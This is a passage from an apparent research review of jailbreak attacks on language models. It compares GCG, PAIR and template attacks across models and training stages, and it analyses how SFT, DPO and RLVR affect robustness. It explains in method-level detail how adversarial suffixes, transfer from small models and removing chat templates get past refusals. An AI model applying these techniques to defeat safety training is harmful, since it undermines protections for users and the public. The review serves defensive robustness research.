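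GCG may fail for reasons unrelated to safety, because it searches for added text that makes a model likely to begin its reply with one particular agreeing phrase. Suppose one model begins half of its compliant replies with that phrase, and another begins only one in a thousand that way because it usually starts with a heading. Even if some added text made both models comply every time, the loss would be about 0.7 for the first model and 6.9 for the second. The search could then discard text that already works on the second model.

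GCG succeeded on only 4% of AdvBench requests to gpt-oss 20B in the tests by Tan and colleagues. This might be partly because GCG tries to make a model begin with a fixed phrase of agreement, while gpt-oss 20B naturally writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers also kept their searches short to save computing time. But gpt-oss 20B resisted 72% of PAIR attacks in aiXamine, and PAIR doesn't aim for a fixed opening, so the low GCG rate is probably not just an artefact of the test.

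Research on image classifiers had already run into a related problem, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called obfuscated gradients in 2018. Some defences made the gradient flat, noisy or misleading without removing the inputs that fooled the classifier. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so they failed, and the defences looked strong until someone attacked them in another way. GCG could stall for the same reason. It uses gradients to shortlist changes to the text and then tests the shortlist. If the gradients carry little information, the shortlist will be poor even if a successful jailbreak exists.

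A model that stalls one attack's search can still be vulnerable to another attack. GCG could not reach a low loss on HarmBench's adversarially trained model, but TAP, a relative of PAIR that follows several lines of rewording at once, succeeded on 76.5% of the self-contained requests.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) examined failed attacks in a setting where a reply is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". This definition removes disagreement about what counts as harm. It also removes the mismatch between a reply's opening and the harm, because a reply that begins with "Purple" is already a violation.

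The researchers used DPO to train three 7-billion-parameter chat models, including Llama 2, to avoid the word "purple". On ordinary questions that invite it, such as what colour red and blue make, all three avoided it 100% of the time. The researchers then ran GCG on ten training questions and added the resulting text to the test questions, which reduced the models' avoidance rate to at most 3.5%.

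Next, the researchers trained the models on examples of that added text. The retrained models avoided the word 100% of the time on new text found by searching against the models as they were before this training. When the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models, the rate fell to 8.7% for one and to zero for Vicuna. A test that used only text from the earlier models would have missed this failure.

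Llama 2 was the exception at first. GCG made little progress against the retrained version as long as the search included the model's usual chat template. Once the researchers removed the template from the search, the model avoided the word only 7.7% of the time. Someone who ran the standard attack and stopped would have concluded that Llama 2 had a special resistance. (An attacker who runs the weights can choose the template, so this is a realistic kind of access for an open-weight model, though not for one behind a company's interface.)

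The training did make the attack harder. On one of the models, the search needed 100 steps before any of this training, 500 after the DPO training and 2,300 after training on attacks, and it also needed longer added text after training.

Adaptive attacks are designed or rerun with a particular defence in mind. Mazeika and colleagues argued that they matter most for filters and other parts outside the model, and that a standard set of attacks can more easily test a defence built into the weights. This is partly right, because GCG and PAIR run afresh on each model and so adapt somewhat to its weights. But Kim and colleagues retrained Llama 2 to build a defence into its weights, and the standard search still produced the wrong result until they changed its setup. The problem extends beyond that toy task. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences that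 had looked nearly unbreakable in their original evaluations.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

If a persistent enough attacker can break most models, it may be more useful to measure how much time and money an attack takes. The number of queries is a poor measure of this because attacks use queries so differently. According to Robey, PAIR finds a successful prompt in an average of 34 seconds for about three cents. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU to run GCG on one request to a 7-billion-parameter model.

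*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the computation an attack uses instead. The idea comes from classical computer security, which rates a system by the effort needed to break it. The paper counts floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, usually in trillions (TFLOPs). One pass through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The total for an attack includes running the target, the judge and any attacking model, plus computing gradients if the attack needs them.

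The empirical risk is the share of $N$ requests on which the attack has succeeded within $\lambda$ steps:

$$\hat{R}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the attack on request } i \text{ succeeds within } \lambda \text{ steps}]$$

This is an ordinary attack success rate at a stated budget. Let $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ be the average computation spent per request by that point, with each search stopping at its first success. Plotting $\hat{R}$ against $\bar{C}$ gives a curve that shows how risk grows with spending, and two numbers summarize it. Compute to 50% risk is the spending at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests:

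$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}$$

If the attack never gets that far within the budget, the value is infinite. Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount spent:

$$\mathrm{AE} = \frac{1}{\bar{C}_{\max}}\int \hat{R}\, d\bar{C}$$

A high value means that the attack gains a lot of risk for little computation. (The formula as published gives an average risk without a unit. The reported values are in risk per TFLOP, so the researchers presumably divided by computation once more.)

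An infinite compute to 50% risk does not prove that a model is safe. GCG's value on Qwen3 4B is infinite because the attack reached only 36% risk within ten steps, but PAIR reached 50% with 31.3 TFLOPs and ended at 98%.

Ehghaghi and colleagues used these measures to compare three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes but similar safety tuning. They ran each attack for up to ten steps on HarmBench's self-contained requests, with ten random seeds. The "templates" attack applies one of eight hand-written disguises, chosen at random, at each step.

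| Measure | Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| | PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| | Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| Average efficiency (thousandths of risk per TFLOP) | GCG | 25.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| | PAIR | 30.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| | Templates | 59.6 | 36.8 | 23.0 |
| Success rate after ten steps (%) | GCG | 99 | 81 | 73 |
| | PAIR | 99 | 97 | 97 |
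| | Templates | 99 | 98 | 94 |

Reaching 50% risk took 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest with GCG, and 2.8 times as much with templates. The researchers conclude that size protects well against compute-intensive gradient attacks but hardly at all against attacks that need little compute.

Most of the 20-fold difference would appear even if the larger model were no harder to break. Nearly all of GCG's compute goes to running the target, and the 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters as the 0.5B one, so the same number of steps would take up to 15 times as much compute. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 or somewhat more for additional searching. With templates, the judge accounts for a larger share of the compute and uses the same amount whatever the target, which hides some of the growth.

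The success rates are better evidence that size made a difference, since they don't depend on how much compute each step takes. GCG's success rate fell by 26 points between 0.5B and 7B, while the rates for the other two attacks fell by at most 5. But the searches were very short, and a longer one might have closed the gap. Ten steps of GCG covered at most 1,280 candidates per request, a two-hundredth of what JailbreakBench allowed. The judge was also a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and Chao and colleagues had rejected its predecessor as a judge because it often refused to do the task.

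These results qualify HarmBench's finding that robustness does not depend on size, but they do not contradict it. HarmBench compared models of 7 billion parameters and up at equal numbers of steps, whereas the Qwen2.5 models stop at 7 billion. Xu, Liu and Liu also concluded that size does not matter, but AutoDAN's success fell with size in all three families they tested: from 32% to 10% between Llama 2 7B and 70B, from 12% to zero between Llama 3 8B and 70B, and from 94% to 74% between Qwen1.5 7B and 72B. PAIR's success showed no such pattern, so size may help against some searches and not others.

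When an attacker can choose among methods, the one that needs the least compute matters most to the model's safety. At 7B, templates reached 50% risk with about a seventeenth of the compute GCG needed, so making GCG need more would do little to protect the model. An attacker can also avoid searching on a large target by searching on a small model and reusing the text. When Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen2.5 0.5B and reused the text on Qwen3 8B, it worked for 15% of requests. Further searching on the small model soon stopped helping, which suggests that reused text works for some requests with little compute, but not for most.

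## Imitation, preference optimization and reinforcement learning

The evidence is mixed on whether RLHF makes models harder to jailbreak. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with RLHF, and they are much harder to break than Vicuna, which its developers only taught to imitate conversations with ChatGPT. This suggests that RLHF makes models more robust and that more RLHF would help further. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found support for this view when they compared 13 models. But Ehghaghi and colleagues followed one model through its training stages and found that it became easier to break after SFT.

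### Refusals without robustness

Six of the 13 open-weight models had gone through preference optimization for safety, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. The other seven, including Vicuna, Koala and OpenChat, had not.

Meade and colleagues attacked the models with GCG. Each search looked for a single piece of added text that would work on 25 AdvBench requests at once. It tried 512 candidates per step and could run for 24 hours, and the researchers repeated it three times per model. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the replies. The reported measure was the change in attack success rate:

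$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with added text}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}}\right)$$

The subtraction stops a model's ordinary compliance from counting as a success for the attack, but it also limits how vulnerable a weak model can look. Koala complied with 32% of plain AdvBench requests, so its ΔASR could not exceed 68 points.

Searches on the preference-optimized models often failed. On Llama 2 13B, they raised the attack success rate (ΔASR) by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of the three searches never obtained a harmful reply, so the third must have worked on 3 of the 25 requests. Zou and colleagues had used text optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco models against commercial models, but this text had no effect on Llama 2 7B or Gemma 7B.

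To test whether imitation alone could produce this resistance, the researchers fine-tuned several models from the pretrained Llama 2 7B weights using only SFT, and kept Llama 2's chat template and system prompt. The last column gives the average result across five sets of plain harmful requests.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Meta's own, including RLHF | 0.0 |
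| DistilLlama2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat's replies to prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT | 0.2 |
| Saferpaca 7B | About 20,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples | 2.1 |
| SelfAlign 7B | Replies that a base model wrote by following a few human-written guidelines | 4.8 |

All three imitation models look reasonably safe on plain requests, where DistilLlama2 did better than either Starling model. But GCG broke all three within the first few steps. It took much longer to break Llama 2 and Starling, and sometimes failed. The text that broke imitation models also worked on requests that were not used in the search. For the four imitation models examined most closely, it was even more effective on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the original 25.

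DistilLlama2 is the most informative case. It had the same pretrained weights, template and system prompt as Llama 2 7B Chat and refused plain requests almost as reliably, but it was less resistant to jailbreaks, so none of these shared features can explain Llama 2's resistance. A model can evidently learn when to refuse from Llama 2's replies without learning whatever makes those refusals hard to overcome.

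DistilLlama2's weaker resistance to jailbreaks could be due to its training data rather than the lack of preference optimization. Meta's training included many harmful prompts from people who were trying to break the model. DistilLlama2 trained on the sort of thing people ask ChatGPT, which is mostly harmless, so it probably saw few refusals, and even fewer refusals of disguised requests. Separating the effect of the method from that of the data would require fine-tuning a model on Llama 2's replies to the prompts Meta used for safety training, which aren't public.

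Llama 2 was also less resistant than the main results suggest. Meade and colleagues repeated part of Zou and colleagues' original experiment, with randomly chosen AdvBench requests and phrase matching as the judge. Three searches on Llama 2 7B averaged 50% success on the requests used in the search and 38% on new ones. The averages for Vicuna 7B were 88.5% and 75.8%. Phrase matching overcounts successes, but the Llama 2 searches also varied widely, and the best reached 84.6% on the requests used in the search. Requiring one text to work on many requests also makes Llama 2 look more resistant, since in HarmBench this requirement reduced GCG's success rate far more against Llama 2 70B than against Vicuna.

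### OpenChat, Starling and the system prompt

OpenChat 3.5 and the first Starling model look closely matched. Starling is generally described as OpenChat 3.5 with further preference training, although Meade and colleagues do not say so. They gave both models the same chat template and system prompt. OpenChat 3.5 gave harmful replies to 2.2% of plain requests, and Starling to 2.9%.

Text optimized on other models mostly failed against Starling, but it also often failed against OpenChat. If Starling did start from OpenChat, some of its resistance to transferred text may predate the preference training.

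The system prompt may also explain why some models resisted. Llama 2, OpenChat and Starling received Llama 2's system prompt, which tells the model not to give harmful or illegal content, while Vicuna and Guanaco received a neutral one. OpenChat was the researchers' main example of a model that resisted transferred text without preference optimization for safety, but it was also the only one of the seven that received the safety prompt. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because DistilLlama2 had it too and was quickly jailbroken, while Gemma resisted without any system prompt. But the difference in prompts does confound the comparison between Starling and Vicuna.

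HarmBench's results are another reason to doubt that preference optimization is enough. The models tested included Starling, but only Llama 2 kept GCG's success rate below half. Zephyr, which complied with most harmful requests even without an attack, had also been trained with DPO, but only to make it more helpful.

### Tulu 3, stage by stage

Tulu 3 8B allows a better comparison because the Allen Institute released a checkpoint after each stage of its training. All the checkpoints descend from the same Llama 3.1 weights. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four of them with the same three attacks and ten-step limit that they used on the Qwen2.5 models. These are the success rates, in percent, on HarmBench's self-contained requests:

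| Checkpoint | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After SFT | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| After DPO | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| After RLVR | 54 | 79 | 90 |

SFT produced all of the resistance, and DPO then removed much of it. The effect of RLVR depended on the attack. The success rate of templates rose by 23 points, while PAIR's rose slightly and GCG's rose by 2 points, which is within the margin of error. If every try were independent and every request equally hard, the template rates would correspond to about a 7% chance of success per try after SFT and 21% after RLVR.

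The results on JailbreakBench's requests were always within 6 points of these, but the two benchmarks share some requests, so this is not a fully independent check. The SFT checkpoint was also the hardest to break of the chat models that the researchers attacked directly on HarmBench, although the others, from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, had been through later training stages.

The PAIR figures may include false successes because the judge received the rewritten request instead of the original, and could count a success even after the rewriting had made the request harmless. In one published example, a request for help pirating files gradually became a question about sharing open-source software. The SFT checkpoint answered with an innocuous guide, which the judge marked unsafe. Part of the rise in the PAIR figures could therefore reflect a growing willingness to answer harmless questions.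 GCG and the templates don't have this problem because they keep the original request.

The developers' own tests support the same conclusion. *Tulu 3* reports how often each checkpoint refused prompts from two existing jailbreak collections, Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger. Ettinger and colleagues report JailbreakTrigger scores for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's later model. Higher numbers mean more resistance.

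| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B, Do-Anything-Now | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Tulu 3 70B, JailbreakTrigger | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, JailbreakTrigger | 84.8 | 85.2 | 79.2 |

Tulu 3 lost resistance at both sizes, mostly during DPO. In Olmo 3, the DPO stage made no real difference and the loss came afterwards, so the loss is not specific to one training method. These tests used fixed prompts, so they are weaker evidence about robustness than the attacks by Ehghaghi and colleagues. However, they used different judges and prompts, so the same decline in Tulu 3 is unlikely to be a coincidence.

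The decline also started from a high level. After all its training stages, Tulu 3 8B still scored 62.0 on Do-Anything-Now, compared with 45.0 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model built on the same pretrained weights.

### How both results can hold

Meade and colleagues found that models with preference optimization were harder to break than models without it, while Ehghaghi and colleagues found that adding it made a model easier to break. These findings are compatible because the two studies used different supervised fine-tuning and different preference optimization.

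The imitation models that Meade and colleagues trained learned from at most a couple of thousand safety examples, or only from the harmful requests that happened to appear in ordinary conversations. Tulu 3's developers used much more safety data in SFT, and much of it was worded like jailbreaks. That kind of data seems to help. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found that adding more of it to the fine-tuning of an earlier Tulu model improved refusal of both plain and adversarial requests, with no loss of general ability. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on HarmBench, which reduced attack success by an average of 27.9%, and by 26.1% on a new set of requests. Imitation can therefore make models more resistant to attacks, at least when the examples cover more than plain requests.

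The preference data also differed. Meta trained a separate safety reward model for Llama 2, whereas most of Tulu 3's preference data compared replies on general qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. If the more helpful reply wins on most prompts, preference optimization can teach a model to comply more readily, and this may extend to disguised harmful requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues offer the related explanation that DPO overfits to a fixed set of comparisons containing few attacks. Both explanations fit the results, but testing them would require running DPO from the same SFT checkpoint with and without preference data about attacks.

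Different search budgets are a less convincing explanation for why the studies' results differ. Meade and colleagues let GCG run for up to a day, while Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped after ten steps. But the imitation models in the earlier study were jailbroken within the first few steps, so a short search would probably have ranked those models in the same order. Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint might not keep its lead in a longer search, because GCG's 31% success rate after ten steps could be much higher after a thousand. Nobody seems to have run the longer search on all the checkpoints.

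### What "more RLHF" can mean

It is hard to test whether more RLHF makes a model more robust, partly because "more" can mean several things. A developer can separately increase the number of rounds of collecting comparisons and retraining, the share of safety examples, the weight given to the reward, and how far the model is allowed to move from where it started.

Llama 2 is the usual example of a model tuned over many rounds. Meta released only the final chat models, though, so outsiders cannot attack the intermediate versions to see what each round added. Llama 2's robustness could have come from the first round, the last one, or the prompts that Meta collected along the way.

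The share of safety examples in a model's training data can be a misleading guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. Safety examples made up about 9% of Saferpaca's training data, more than twice the share in the SFT data for Olmo 3's 7B reasoning model, yet GCG broke Saferpaca almost immediately. The Olmo 3 data had about 45 times as many safety examples. The share also doesn't show whether the examples resemble attacks.

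The weight of the reward and the distance from the starting model are linked. Reinforcement learning on language models commonly maximizes an objective of this form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x, Y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the reward for reply $Y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away. A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more weight. DPO is based on the same trade-off.

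Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, work out what this objective does to safety. They treat a reply as following one of a limited number of paths $r$, each with an average reward $g_x(r)$. The best possible model under the objective then chooses a path with probability

$$p^\star(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of every path by a factor that grows with its reward.

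Suppose a model refuses a certain disguised request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. Training raises the compliance rate to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. If the reward is instead 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, compliance falls to 4% and 0.2% respectively. Giving the reward more weight by lowering $\beta$ amplifies the effect of training in whichever direction the reward points, so more RLHF can make a model either more or less robust.

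Two results about safety follow from the formula. If the reward is unrelated to whether a reply is safe, then the share of safe replies doesn't change. If it is related, the change in the probability of a safe reply is at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2\left(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)}$$

where $\chi^2$ is another measure of the distance between the trained model and the starting one. This limit is useful only when the models are close. In the example with compliance at 86%, it comes to about 2.5, but a probability can never change by more than 1 anyway. Cho and colleagues used values of $\beta$ of 0.001 or less in their own training, at which the formula's ideal model would be very far from its starting point. Any safety that survived such training probably did so because the reward had little to do with safety, or because the training stopped well short of the ideal.

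### Rewards for mathematics and code

The researchers tested the prediction on Qwen2.5 models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code. Across five sets of plain harmful requests, the rate of harmful replies fell by an average of 3.2 points after RLVR. For two models that had instead learned mathematical reasoning through SFT, the rate rose by 24.8 points.

The average for RLVR makes it look somewhat safer than it is. Much of the improvement came from versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which had little safety to lose because it gave harmful replies to 62.6% of the largest set of requests before the training. On the same set, the rate for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, which had already had safety tuning, rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after RLVR. The two SFT models trained from it reached 27.5% and 50.3%. On the four smaller sets, RLVR hardly changed the Instruct model's rates. RLVR therefore did much less damage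 than SFT on reasoning examples, but it wasn't always harmless.

None of this work measured resistance to attacks that search for a jailbreak, and DistilLlama2 shows that a low rate of harmful replies to plain requests can reveal little about that resistance. The findings are still consistent with RLVR having changed little for Tulu 3 under GCG and PAIR, but they don't explain the jump for templates.

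Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that RLVR's all-or-nothing rewards can lead a model to give less priority to well-judged refusals. Among the works they cite for this is a position paper, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which also warns that RLVR can make models easier to jailbreak. One of its main reasons is that longer written reasoning gives attackers more to exploit, but this applies poorly to Tulu 3, which does not write long reasoning before its answers.

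A more specific possible explanation is that Tulu 3's developers used RLVR to reward precise instruction following as well as mathematics. A program checked whether replies obeyed constraints on, for example, format or wording. Several of the templates work by imposing such constraints. A model that has learned to put formatting demands ahead of almost everything else may also satisfy them when they accompany a harmful request. This would explain why the RLVR stage helped templates so much more than GCG, but it remains a guess until someone repeats the stage with only the mathematical rewards.

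### Changing the training without changing the method

Experiments with a single training method also suggest that the choice of method explains little about a model's resistance. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that introduces the training in stages. Averaged over three training runs of each version, the staged version reduced GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 10.4% on Llama 3 8B, from 31.6% to 13.4% on Qwen3 8B, and from 16.4% to 2.7% on Yi 1.5 9B.

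These differences are about as large as the one between Tulu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints, though both sets of models had gone through DPO. The benefit varied by attack, and for PAIR on Llama 3 8B, the two versions' results were too close to tell apart.

The choice of ordinary training examples also affects resistance to jailbreaks. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces losses of safety to particular examples and removes them before training. With the training otherwise unchanged, GCG's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0% on Qwen 3 1.7B and from 38.0% to 30.3% on Llama 3.2 1B. Removing examples at random did not help, so the gain did not come simply from training on less data.

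### Reinforcement learning aimed at safety

RLVR can also reward safety directly. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a setup in which a safety classifier replaces the program that checks mathematical answers. A reply earns the reward only if it is safe and does not refuse needlessly. Two models can therefore both have been trained with RLVR even though one was rewarded for safe replies and the other for correct mathematical answers.

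Results with such rewards can differ greatly from Tulu 3's. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to draft an answer and check it before replying. The model's average safety score across a range of jailbreak methods rose from 90.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 99.3% after reinforcement learning.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a more troubling case. Its developers took Qwen3 4B, already a finished chat model, and gave it further reinforcement learning for safety. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked both versions, with these success rates in percent:

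| Requests | Attack | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | PAIR | 98 | 75 |
| | Templates | 86 | 83 |
| | GCG | 36 | 67 |
| JailbreakBench | PAIR | 96 | 74 |
| | Templates | 83 | 84 |
| | GCG | 28 | 63 |

The extra training made PAIR less successful and GCG about twice as successful. Someone testing the model with only one of these attacks would therefore have judged the training an improvement or a failure depending on which attack they used. The differences are far larger than the margins of error and appear on both benchmarks, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

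Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the split between PAIR and GCG to a mismatch between the training prompts and GCG's prompts. SafeRL trained on adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which resemble PAIR's rewritings, while GCG finds strings of tokens that nobody would write. This plausibly explains why the training did not help against GCG, but not why GCG succeeded much more often than before, since training that is irrelevant to an attack should leave its success rate roughly unchanged.

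The templates also fit this explanation poorly. Most of them are in ordinary language, so SafeRL's training should have lowered their success rate too, but the rate barely changed.

Something about the new training must have made the model easier for GCG to attack. SafeRL's reward also discouraged needless refusals, which could have made the model more likely to open with a friendly phrase even when it went on to give a safe answer. GCG searches for text that makes such an opening likely, so its search would have been easier. The small judge model might also have marked some of those safe but cooperative answers as harmful.

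In the early steps of PAIR, SafeRL was the easier of the two models to break, and it became the harder one only with a larger attack budget. PAIR's first step is the plain request, so more of SafeRL's responses may have been judged harmful before the attack had changed anything. In that case, GCG's higher success rate against SafeRL would partly reflect a worse starting point. Reporting the change in attack success rate, as Meade and colleagues did, would show how much. A longer search that targets each model's usual way of agreeing would then show whether SafeRL is more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks or just easier to break in ten steps.

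## Safety data and the range of requests refused

The same training method can make a model more or less resistant to attack, depending on the training examples. Safety data can be broad or narrow in two separate ways. Topic breadth is the range of harms it covers, such as fraud, weapons and harassment. Phrasing breadth is the range of wordings for each harm, from plain requests to other languages, role-play, coded text and innocent-looking pretexts. For example, a dataset of plainly worded requests about every kind of crime has high topic breadth but low phrasing breadth, while a dataset of a few weapons requests, each disguised in hundreds of ways, has low topic breadth but high phrasing breadth.

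Missing topics and missing phrasings in the safety data should affect attacks differently. If a model never learned to refuse a topic, attacks on that topic should succeed quickly, perhaps without any search. If the data covers every topic but only in plain wording, the model should refuse plain requests on all of them, but a disguise that works for one topic should work for most others. The text that GCG adds to a request is an extreme case of unfamiliar phrasing.

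*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) suggests why unfamiliar phrasing can get an unsafe request past a safety-tuned model. In its experiments, mostly on synthetic data, safety fine-tuning led a model to represent safe and unsafe requests in separate clusters. The model represented jailbreak prompts more like safe requests than unsafe ones, so the prompts did not trigger a refusal.

### What developers have documented

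Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes an attempt to cover both topics and phrasings. Annotators wrote prompts that combined a type of harm with a style of attack. The harms were crime, hateful or otherwise harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law. The styles included role-play, false premises, misspelling, metaphor and languages other than English. The annotators also wrote safe replies, but after a few thousand Meta switched to RLHF, in which annotators compared the model's replies and chose the safest.

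More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, also attacked the models by hand, and Meta used the results for further training. They found, for example, that early versions often refused to give harmful material directly but would include it in a song or story. Over several rounds, the number of successful attack prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7B model. On average, each new version rejected 90% of the prompts that had worked on the previous one.

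The full safety set for the RLHF stage had about 100,000 examples, compared with 900,000 for helpfulness. The proportion of safety data was close to Saferpaca's, but there were about 50 times as many safety examples. Meta has not released the prompts or the number for each combination of harm and style, so outsiders cannot tell how evenly the annotators covered these combinations.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes human-written test prompts for each risk category, ranging from direct requests to sophisticated jailbreaks. Including borderline requests that the model should answer, there are more than 4,000 prompts per language or capability. These prompts are part of Meta's internal benchmarks, so they do not show how broad the training data was.

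Some open projects disclose more. Tulu 3's safety data is public. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an openly developed 65-billion-parameter model, lists the components of that model's safety data as direct harmful requests, adversarial ones, and harmless requests that look risky.

For many other models, only a sentence or two of information is public. Mazeika and colleagues summarized what was known about the models in HarmBench. The last two columns give attack success rates, in percent, on the self-contained requests.

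| Model | Documented safety training | Plain request | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Several rounds of manual attack and retraining | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Data annotated for concerns such as violence, bias and pornography | 7.0 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Filtered pretraining text, manual attacks, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | 14.0 | 80.5 |
| Koala 7B | Adversarial prompts from two existing collections | 49.5 | 82.5 |
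| Mistral 7B | No specific measures | 46.0 | 88.0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | No specific measures | 50.5 | 85.5 |

Baichuan 2's safety training, as described, looks at least as thorough as Llama 2's, but GCG succeeded against Baichuan 2 more than twice as often. Koala's developers included adversarial prompts to improve safety, but the model still complied with about as many plain requests as two models with no specific safety measures. These short descriptions omit the number of examples, the difficulty of the prompts, and the quality of the replies, which probably matter most.

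### Weak spots by topic

Attack success rates in HarmBench, averaged over all attacks and open-weight models, were similar for every type of harm except copyright. But the Llama 2 and GPT families were most vulnerable on misinformation, and the Baichuan 2 and Starling families on chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that training data strongly influences which harms are hard to elicit.

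However, a lack of misinformation examples in the safety data does not obviously explain Llama 2's apparent weakness on that topic, since Meta's red team included specialists in social media misinformation and its annotators had a disinformation label for prompts. Misinformation may be harder to learn to refuse, because a persuasive essay built on a false claim looks much like any other persuasive essay. The apparent weakness also depends on the test's categories. In Meta's evaluation, Llama 2 had relatively more violations on unqualified advice, which is not a HarmBench category.

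A model can seem safe across a broad category of requests yet still answer harmful ones on a specific topic within it. *ALERT* (2024), a benchmark with more than 45,000 prompts in 32 narrow categories, found that even models generally considered safe gave unsafe replies about using or trafficking cannabis. Some of these replies may reflect a difference in policy, since cannabis is legal in some places.

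Ehghaghi and colleagues used the template attack to compare HarmBench's six categories other than copyright on Qwen3 4B and its safety-trained version, SafeRL. On SafeRL, reaching 50% risk took about five times as much compute for harassment and bullying as for cybercrime. Safety training had raised the overall compute needed to reach 50% risk only slightly, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs.

In some categories, the attack gained more risk per unit of compute against SafeRL than against the original model. The paper's text and its figure caption both list cybercrime and illegal activities among these categories. For the third, the text lists chemical and biological weapons and drugs, but the caption lists misinformation, which the text includes among the biggest improvements.

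Disinformation was also among the biggest improvements on JailbreakBench, which makes the text's account of misinformation more plausible. The spread on that benchmark was about threefold, from expert advice to privacy. Attacks became more efficient for malware and hacking, fraud, privacy and government decision-making. Attacks for hacking therefore became more efficient on both benchmarks, although the benchmarks share some requests.

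Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that uneven safety data caused these differences, citing a finding that safety datasets cover some harms over three times as much as others. But they did not count the topics in SafeRL's own data. SafeRL's developers sampled eight replies to each candidate training prompt and dropped the prompt if all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe. If Qwen3 4B almost always complied with requests on a topic, few of those prompts would have remained, even if the original data covered the topic well. This filtering could explain why the model stayed weak on a topic after training, but not why it became weaker. The category results are also less certain than the overall results, because the 200 requests were divided among six categories, an average of about 33 each.

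### Requests that come with context

HarmBench's requests with supporting text succeeded more often than its self-contained ones. The size of the difference depended on the attack. These are average success rates, in percent, over the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested with each attack:

| Attack | Self-contained | With supporting text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 23.9 | 46.2 |
| Human-written templates | 31.9 | 41.4 |
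| PAIR | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| GCG | 69.1 | 74.8 |

Models complied with plain requests nearly twice as often when the requests came with supporting text, but GCG's success rate was less than 6 points higher. For an early version of GPT-4, compliance with plain requests was 10% without supporting text and 52% with it. One possible reason is that safety data consists mostly of short, self-contained requests, so a long prompt full of specific details is unlike most of that data. But the requests with supporting text also ask for different things than those without it, so the text may not account for the whole difference.

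Llama 2 7B's compliance with plain requests, by contrast, rose only from zero to 3%, while GCG's success rate against it rose from 34.5% to 58%. The model could still recognize nearly all the contextual requests as harmful, but GCG overcame its refusals more easily.

Answers to the requests with context are also more useful to someone who means harm. One of the researchers searched the web for ten minutes for each of 20 such requests and did not find an answer to any of them. In the same test, answers turned up for half of the requests sampled from AdvBench.

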